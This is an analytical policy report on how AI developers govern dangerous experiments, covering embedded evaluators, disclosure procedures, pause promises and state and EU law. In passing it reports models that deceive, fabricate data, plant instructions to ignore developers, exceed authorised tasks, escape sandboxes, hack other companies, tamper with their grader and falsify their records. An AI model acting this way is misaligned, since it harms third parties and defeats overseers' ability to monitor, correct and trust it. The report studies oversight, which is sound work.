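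Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over what the evaluators publish, and this has already had some effect. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but they thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A company with full control over publication might well have cut the second judgment.

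METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they have to rely on METR's interpretation of it. A drug company can also keep trial data from its competitors, but the regulator still sees the data.

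OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The ban on results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because AI experiments almost by definition involve unreleased models. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but is part of the organisation under review.

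METR's assignment at OpenAI comes closer to reviewing an experiment. It will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. METR sets its own priorities within that run, whereas Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks Goodfire's assignment looks like contract work. He welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

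Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who uncovered the wiki episode, made a similar complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. The complaint is strong in light of the Hugging Face case, where warnings were scattered among staff who didn't know what their colleagues had seen. An assessor who reads only model transcripts could miss such warnings again.

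Another difference is that publication can be delayed. OpenAI's September principles allow a developer time to fix problems before assessors publish them, and the November programme includes periods for responsible disclosure. A delay is sensible for a report that would reveal an open security hole to attackers, but less so for criticism of managers' decisions. METR published its two assessments of Anthropic a week after its work there ended.

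No assessor at either company appears to have the power to refuse or halt an experiment. Unlike an ethics board, an embedded assessor studies what the company has already done and can at most embarrass it afterwards. The OpenAI agreements last for weeks or months, so the assessors depend on the company to invite them back. METR and Transluce take no payment for this work, so it does not make them financially dependent.

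### Monitoring, pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI has also introduced a monitoring requirement for training runs and tests and a 30-minute rule for severe alerts. From August 2026, it announced pauses in training too. The monitoring requirement addresses the most obvious failure in the Hugging Face case, which was that OpenAI's automated monitors were not running on the hacking test. The 30-minute rule would probably have made less difference, because staff did trace the alarm of 27 June to the test and let the run continue.

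A training pause works like a trial's stopping rule only if the company wrote down the trigger in advance. If managers decide case by case, the pause depends on how worried they are and how badly they want the model. Who may stop a run, and on what grounds, therefore matters more than how fast they respond. OpenAI can also relax these rules without an outsider's consent.

Outsiders will get some idea of whether the monitors work. METR has already stress-tested them and has a preliminary agreement to do so again, according to the OpenAI statement that Mowshowitz quotes. Apollo will assess whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning of a model that was covertly working against its developers. These tests are useful, but they don't cover what managers do when a monitor flags a problem.

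Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October, was probably the most expensive step. Reuters reported on 28 September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

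Shelving the model is good evidence that a bad test result can change OpenAI's commercial plans. It is weaker evidence that a bad result would change how OpenAI runs experiments, because OpenAI had already trained and tested the model by then, and cancelling a release doesn't by itself end internal use.

### OpenAI's disclosure procedure

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* contains the most detailed of the new rules. The company published it on 16 September with reports of six incidents. In one, a model searched public code for other people's access keys, then invented earnings data when it couldn't find what it was looking for. In another, an unreleased model from the Astra family added instructions to its own summaries that said to ignore developers' messages.

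Any employee can flag a suspected case. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe what happens next. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review the case and put it on one of three tracks:

- **Ready for disclosure:** OpenAI tells the public within six business days.
- **Minor investigation:** OpenAI tells the public within 12 business days.
- **Larger investigation:** This track is generally for complex cases involving third parties. Disclosure takes longer, and Fried and Sabin give no target for it.

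OpenAI says it favours openness even when it isn't sure that an incident matters. It may publish a first notice before an investigation ends. But security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details, and OpenAI decides when those obligations apply.

Six business days usually come to 8 calendar days, and 12 business days to 16. Those periods are close to the 7 and 15 days a drug company has to report serious reactions. But a drug company has the least time for the worst cases, whereas OpenAI gives itself the most time when an outsider is involved. The breaches of Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, and the takeover of the German wiki, would probably all have gone on the slowest track.

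Delay can be sensible while the affected party fixes a flaw, but that party needs its own warning much sooner. The procedure, as Fried and Sabin describe it, sets no separate deadline for that warning.

Late detection also remains a problem. OpenAI says the six reports cover behaviour it had observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025, so the company may have taken months to spot it.

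An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose an incident, but is overruled, can take the matter to senior leadership. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) forbids retaliation and allows anonymous reporting. This route's weakness is that it ends with the company's leaders. On 29 September, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face breach, and that executives had pushed for faster testing. Assessors from Transluce can take a dispute to the foundation's safety committee. Employees would have a stronger appeal if the disclosure procedure gave them the same right.

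Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company had acted voluntarily because no industry-wide framework set explicit disclosure standards. That is only partly true. As The Next Web points out, the European code that OpenAI had signed sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. But OpenAI's procedure also covers many smaller failures that a code about serious incidents would not cover.

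### The White House commitment

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting with President Trump. This is apparently what Anthropic calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan for internal controls and independent audits. The companies promise to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give oversight staff enough authority to prevent models from hacking into other systems. They also agree to third-party evaluation and to have a committee of independent board members review progress reports on the controls.

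The White House announced no means of enforcing the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which would be an obvious agency to act on a broken public promise because it pursues companies for deceiving consumers.

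Among the agreement's supporters, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it "a start". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though it leaves questions open. The agreement got six companies to accept outside evaluation in principle while Congress was deadlocked.

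Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. Two earlier objections to Amodei's proposals also apply here. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution warned that independent auditing would be "company-controlled" until companies settled and published their measures. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few powerful laboratories in one country agreeing on standards for everybody. Gomez has a commercial interest because his company competes with those laboratories, but smaller developers could end up bound by rules they had no part in writing.

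Tabassi's worry looks justified so far. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its November programme as fulfilling the White House commitment, and he finds that claim plausible. If the programme does fulfil it, a company can meet the commitment with a six-week assessment whose scope it controls. Duball describes no requirement for signatories to register an experiment, commit to a stopping rule or accept a refusal.

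### Scandal, rivalry or expected law?

A scandal determined when OpenAI introduced its disclosure procedure. The company promised a framework on 5 September, the day after the wiki episode became public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes a company statement that it was "past time" to define such standards. OpenAI published the framework 11 days after promising it.

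Scandal explains the embedded assessors less well. METR was already examining unreleased models early in the year, and its report on that work drew on a recent exercise in which embedded testers had attacked a developer's safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's staff started at Anthropic on 12 August, about two weeks after Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins but a month before Amodei's public promise. The breaches probably made Amodei want to announce what had been an occasional research arrangement.

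Altman's promise was also partly a product of rivalry, since he made it in reply to Amodei's. Competition can evidently push a company towards a safety measure as well as away from one, at least when the measure is easy to announce. But when OpenAI had to write contracts, it offered much less than employee-like access.

Developers plausibly adopted these rules in the hope of influencing later ones, since a developer whose own practice becomes the legal standard has little to change when the law takes effect. Chen said he hoped the disclosure procedure would inform "shared standards and regulations", and Altman has called for a federal framework built on safety cases, which OpenAI already writes. Fear of an imminent federal law can't have been the main reason, because Trump opposed legislation and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technology had made the House's earlier AI principles obsolete.

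The courts may have been a more immediate concern than Congress. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic warned prospective shareholders about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". New controls and outside assessors could help either company argue that it takes reasonable care. But if a company ignores its assessors' findings, those findings could hurt its case.

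Developers may have adopted these rules on principle, and the best evidence is that OpenAI gave up a planned release when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But the news came a day before the White House meeting, while the company was under intense scrutiny. Altman acknowledged in September that safety cases and monitoring have "significant costs" and said that slower progress would be worth it. Developers' motives will be easier to judge once the 2026 breaches are no longer in the news and the first agreements have expired. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled its terms.

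## Have developers kept their earlier voluntary promises?

Five of the six companies that signed the White House commitment of September 2026 had signed an earlier set of voluntary commitments in 2023. Frontier developers have also published safety frameworks since 2023, and 16 companies made further promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024. By the end of 2024, the average White House signatory could show that it had done about half of what it promised. Independent reviewers found that four leading developers had weakened the promise most important for AI experiments, to stop work they couldn't make safe.

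### What the companies promised

The Biden administration obtained its commitments in three rounds. Seven companies signed in July 2023, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous abilities (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and label AI-generated sound and images. They also promised to publish what their models could and couldn't do, study the risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues.

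These promises barely covered how a company runs its experiments. The signatories promised to test models before public release, but not to contain the tests or tell anyone about them in advance. The promise to protect model weights came closest to containment.

Anthropic went further in September 2023 with the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of microbiology laboratories. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would need the stricter safeguards of ASL-3. If Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time, it would pause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. METR, an evaluation group that supported such frameworks and had advised on them, predicted in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023)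 that voluntary commitments would not adequately contain the risks, and described the frameworks as a first step.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks of this kind. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, so it could raise them and still technically keep the promise.

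Two years later, some signatories had not published a framework. Seven of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had signed at Seoul. Of those seven, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had frameworks, but France's Mistral and China's Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) did not.

### How the White House signatories scored

The most careful check on any of these promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a peer-reviewed study by Wang, Huang and colleagues. They used the wording of the eight commitments to divide them into 30 specific actions. A company got one point for each action that its own published documents showed it had taken. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on evidence up to the end of 2024, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

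The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Meta scored 67 per cent and Nvidia 50. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent.

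The averages hide very large differences between promises.

| Promised action | Companies that documented it (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report unsuitable uses of the model | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Red-team for every type of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
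| Give trust and safety teams real power | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

The commitment to label AI-generated content had the highest average score, at 92 per cent. Half the companies got full marks automatically because they made no models that produce sound or images, and the other half averaged 84 per cent. The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest average, at 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero on it. The commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws averaged 34 per cent.

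### What public documents leave out

The companies may have kept more of their promises than a score of 53 per cent suggests, because only the commitment on public reporting obliged them to publish anything. Wang and colleagues would have given no points to a company that guarded its weights well but kept the details from thieves, or that briefed the government in confidence. Secrecy can't explain every zero, though, because at least one company found something it could safely publish about each of the weight-security actions.

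The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even where the company's other conduct undercut it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Every company got the point for joining a forum simply by belonging to a government-run consortium. The study also cannot show what the promises changed, since companies would probably have done some of what they promised anyway, such as advertising their models' abilities.

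Some of the uncertainty comes from the promises' vague wording, which was a large part of why the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their 480 judgments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as keeping them, and that companies report publicly on their progress. The White House commitment of 2026 doesn't appear to have solved this problem.

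The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes an index of how responsibly AI companies behave in general, not just whether they keep their promises. For the July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, so a company can lose marks for not endorsing it without having broken any promise.

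The index covers AI experiments in more depth than the White House study does. Its reviewers found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use, and it admitted that the outside testers finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

But the index also shows how much a review of documents can miss. When the reviewers received their evidence on 3 June 2026, OpenAI's agents had already started using the German wiki as a message board, and Google's model had already broken into three companies during a test, but the public didn't know about either incident. The reviewers placed OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it tested for a wide range of dangers. They could see that OpenAI ran dangerous tests, but had almost no way of knowing how safely it ran them. The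 Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume they are telling the truth.

Companies may also be disclosing less than they used to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) scored developers on their disclosure of 100 types of information about how they build their models and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index, which added new companies, introduced new indicators and made several old ones harder to satisfy (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. New entrants can't explain that drop, since Meta was already in the index, but stricter criteria may explain some of it. The researchers' summary for Stanford HAI, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, attributes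 the differences between companies mainly to how much each one chooses to value transparency, because no incentive pushes the whole industry in one direction.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A promise to pause is the closest thing in a safety framework to a trial's stopping rule. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind and withdrew it on 24 February 2026.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, shows that the promise always had an exception and traces its wording through successive versions. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

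Anthropic had relaxed smaller rules too. In the policy's public history, Anthropic (2026) admits that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of other rounds. It responded partly by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that those safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model.

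Some of these changes were sensible, and Anthropic published them all, but it didn't need an outsider's agreement to make them. Investigators in a drug trial need the ethics board's approval to change their protocol. Changes to Anthropic's policy need the approval of its own board, which consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors.

The February revision was much larger.

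| | Before 24 February 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic pauses development and deployment if it can't put adequate safeguards in place | Anthropic promises to delay only if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards |
| Stronger future safeguards | Anthropic commits to them but can lower them if a rival doesn't match them | Anthropic recommends them to the whole industry and commits to a weaker set alone |
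| Protecting weights from hostile states | Required at a later safety level | Recommended to the industry |
| Reporting | Reports on a model's abilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, including some internal models |

Both remaining promises to delay apply only to what Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls "highly capable" models, meaning models that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. A hacking test on a weaker model wouldn't trigger either promise. In April, Anthropic clarified in the policy that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. The July 2026 version still contains the section on competitors.

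Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. If it stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) adds that its thresholds turned out to be much vaguer than it expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that they are safe, but passing doesn't prove that they are dangerous. Stronger models are available by the time longer laboratory studies finish. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act by the time the most demanding safeguards became necessary, but they hadn't. Security researchers at RAND think that the highest level of protection for model weights is currently impossible, and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

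Critics replied that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can cancel the commitment when keeping it becomes inconvenient. One critic, commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Another believed that people had made career decisions because of the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous, and he treated this as a matter of trust.

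Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, answers in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions specifically allowed for rivals who didn't follow similar rules. He accepts that many people took the policy as a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom, and thinks anyone should have expected a completely new kind of policy to change a lot.

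Karnofsky is right about the text, but its exception doesn't justify the revision. The exception applied when a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and Anthropic did not invoke it. The company wrote in February that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while careless ones race ahead, had not yet arisen. It removed the promise before having to decide whether to keep it, so nobody found out whether it would have paused. Removing the promise beforehand is more honest than breaking it in the middle of a dangerous training run, but the result is much the same for anyone who was relying on the pause.

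Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and they would rather a company admit its limits than leave in place a promise it won't honour. They also note that Anthropic didn't lower any existing safeguard. Their strongest criticism is that Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if, by its own reasoning, no company can be careful alone.

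### The other developers' pause promises

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse. A few months later, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their promises to pause. One reviewer noted that OpenAI's updated framework lets the company adjust its requirements according to what competitors do. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

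The index gives much less detail about these three than about Anthropic, and it doesn't establish that they were following Anthropic's example. The common feature is a condition about competitors, which reviewers saw as an incentive for a race to the bottom. If every developer may relax when another does, the least careful one can set the standard for all. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted the findings as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

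Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, went further, saying in the index's online summary that companies now plan to release new systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. Anthropic's revised policy states no such plan, but it lets the company release a model whose risks it considers too high, provided the company explains its reasoning in a risk report. The reviewers still gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade of the nine, a B-.

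### What the frameworks achieved

The frameworks changed what companies did before the law required any company to have one. After Anthropic adopted its framework, eleven other companies adopted their own. Anthropic says its policy forced it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, because it needed them to meet the policy's ASL-3 standard. Some other developers have introduced similar filters.

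Several frameworks have also become stronger in places. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, misalignment and internal use. Anthropic's new risk reports include internal models that pose significantly greater risks than its public ones. This improves the governance of experiments, because the old promises focused heavily on release. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of these reports and to approve the reviewers.

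A company may revise its framework because it has learned something, and a company that could never change its framework would write a very cautious one. Anthropic had good reason to replace tests that were no longer informative. The end of its pause promise is harder to describe as learning, because competition, slow governments and the cost of strong security were all foreseeable in 2023, and the original policy's supporters discussed them then.

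The more recent improvements are also weaker evidence of voluntary restraint than the first frameworks were. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and Europe approached. The companies may have made these improvements because the law would soon require them.

### Did companies keep the cheap promises and drop the costly ones?

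The most demanding parts of trial-style governance let someone refuse or stop valuable work. A good record of keeping easier promises would therefore be little evidence of whether developers would accept those parts.

The White House scores fit this suspicion fairly well. All 16 companies described their models' abilities, which helps to sell them, and all joined a forum, which costs little. Only two documented red-teaming across every type of risk, and hardly any described serious protection for their model weights. But companies also scored badly on some cheap promises. Rewarding people who report flaws costs a company little, and it has every reason to advertise the rewards, yet half of the signatories scored zero on this promise. None satisfied the researchers on helping citizens to understand AI, probably because nobody knew what that promise required. Companies also have the most reason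 to keep costly security measures secret, so the scores may exaggerate the effect of cost.

Anthropic's experience is better evidence, because the same company kept one demanding promise and withdrew another. It built its ASL-3 safeguards and says it could do so alone at reasonable cost. It gave up the promise to pause when it concluded that the later safeguard levels might be impossible to reach alone. Evidently a developer doesn't abandon a promise just because it is demanding, but may do so when keeping it would mean falling behind competitors.

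Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, gives the same explanation for OpenAI's decision to cut the time it spent testing models before release. If a company tests its models for longer, it releases them later, loses customers and may lose the investors it needs to pay for its next model. These pressures can't fully explain OpenAI's conduct, since it later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, though under heavy public scrutiny.

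In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, they would stop only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the US and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. None offered to pause first, or specified what would trigger a pause or who would decide when to end it.

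## What does the law require of AI experiments, and what does it leave out?

No AI law in the US requires a frontier developer to tell a regulator before it starts a dangerous test. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain accidents. Similar laws will take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. The European Union requires an approved plan, registration and informed consent for some AI experiments, but not for the kind of test that went wrong at OpenAI.

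### What California asks for

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, these developers must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

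The parts of the framework that concern experiments must describe how the developer reviews its safeguards before it uses a model extensively inside the company, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risk that a model in internal use will get around oversight. But SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of this, so a developer can comply by accurately describing a weak approach. The developer can also change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

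When a developer releases a model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the role outside evaluators played in them. It doesn't have to publish one for a model it never releases, however dangerous the tests on that model were. Lending a model to outside testers doesn't count as releasing it.

SB 53 does more about internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. These summaries are the closest thing in the law to the running data that a trial's monitoring board receives. But they give the office conclusions rather than data, and SB 53 gives it no power to halt anything in response. The summaries are also exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't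 tell how candid developers are in them.

Staff get some protection too. A developer may not retaliate against an employee who warns the attorney general about a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53, but only if the employee's job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. An on-call engineer who notices odd traffic might not qualify. (California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.)

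### Did the Hugging Face breach count as an incident?

Under SB 53, a developer must report any of four types of "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

| Type of incident | The Hugging Face breach |
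|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury | Doesn't qualify: the breach injured nobody |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Doesn't qualify: the agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, but no known damage came near $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Doesn't qualify: OpenAI lost control, but the breach injured nobody |
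| A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified at a state legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. He was clearly right about the first three types. The agents attacked a company unsupervised and escaped their developer's control, both of which are listed in the definition of catastrophic risk, but they didn't do enough damage to meet it.

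The fourth type is harder to rule out. OpenAI's agents altered the program that graded them and faked entries in their own records, which a lawyer for the state could call deception aimed at the company's monitoring. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool an automated grader, and that stealing test answers doesn't demonstrate a greater risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage. The second argument is probably stronger, but agents that can break into one company unaided might also break into a hospital or a power company.

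Snow testified about two weeks before OpenAI and METR published their findings on the agents' behaviour, so the legislators who heard him couldn't consider the falsified records. The office didn't change its position afterwards, and in September its spokesperson told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every security failure at an AI company. Mission Local also reported that the law didn't cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the German wiki.

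SB 53's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the fourth type of incident, in which a model deceives its developer, and only when the evaluation is "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI's test measured hacking. Some exclusion is sensible, because testers who deliberately provoke deception would otherwise have to report every success. But if officials take it to cover any evaluation, a developer can leave deception unreported in the tests where it has reduced the safeguards.

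If the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it after connecting the attack to its own test, which gave it until 4 August. The warnings in May and June would not have started the 15-day period, because that period begins when a developer discovers an incident, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to search their old runs for incidents.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 resemble California's law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) classes all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on published frameworks, with further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation.

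From 1 January 2027, large developers in New York must publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. The state has already opened registration for developers, but a registered company can still run any number of hacking tests without filing a plan for any of them.

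New York's shorter deadline would improve on California's for a fast-moving attack, but it would have achieved very little in the Hugging Face case. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to tell New York, and it told the public on 21 July. A shorter deadline also makes no difference for incidents that fall outside the law's definition.

Unlike the other two laws, SB 315, which Illinois's governor signed in July 2026, requires independent audits. Large frontier developers must undergo one every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If the auditors can see internal records, they could check whether a developer followed its framework during experiments that nobody outside knew about. They would arrive up to a year after an experiment, however, so the audits can deter careless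 tests, but the auditors couldn't block one beforehand.

### Europe's rules, and its exemptions

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that sells AI in the EU, including American developers, but it largely exempts experiments. Article 2 exempts models and systems that exist solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions.

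Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have extra duties, including reporting serious incidents. They can sign a code of practice to show how they comply. The Next Web reports that signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15 days. These reports go to the European Commission's AI Office and to national authorities, not to the public.

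OpenAI has signed the code, and it probably owed European regulators a report on the Hugging Face incident. Its agents stole credentials and entered another company's database, which is a serious cybersecurity breach in any ordinary sense. OpenAI could argue that the exemption for testing before release applies, since an unreleased model ran about 95 per cent of the agents. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, also took part. Counting from 20 July, the report would have been due by 25 July. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had contacted law enforcement and other government authorities, but it doesn't identify those authorities. In July the Commission couldn't yet fine OpenAI for a missed report, because its power to fine developers of general-purpose models began in August 2026.

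Articles 60 and 61 of the Act come much closer to a clinical-trial regime. Suppose a company wants to try software that ranks job applicants on real applicants before selling it. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company has to go through these steps:

1. It submits a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority and waits for approval. After 30 days without an answer it may generally go ahead, unless national law rules out silent approval.
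2. It registers the test in an EU database.
3. It obtains informed consent from the people taking part. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.
4. It assigns qualified people to oversee the test, and makes sure that they can reverse or disregard the software's decisions.
5. It ends the test within six months, or within a year if it explains the extension to the authority.
6. If a serious incident occurs, it reports this to the authority and fixes the problem at once. If it can't, it has to suspend or end the test.

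The authority can inspect the test without warning, and the company is liable under ordinary liability law for any damage. There are exceptions, mainly for police and border agencies. The database is also less open than a registry of drug trials, because only the authorities can read an entry unless the company agrees to make it public. Still, the regime requires prior approval, registration and consent, and it imposes a duty to stop. SB 53 imposes none of these requirements on an experiment.

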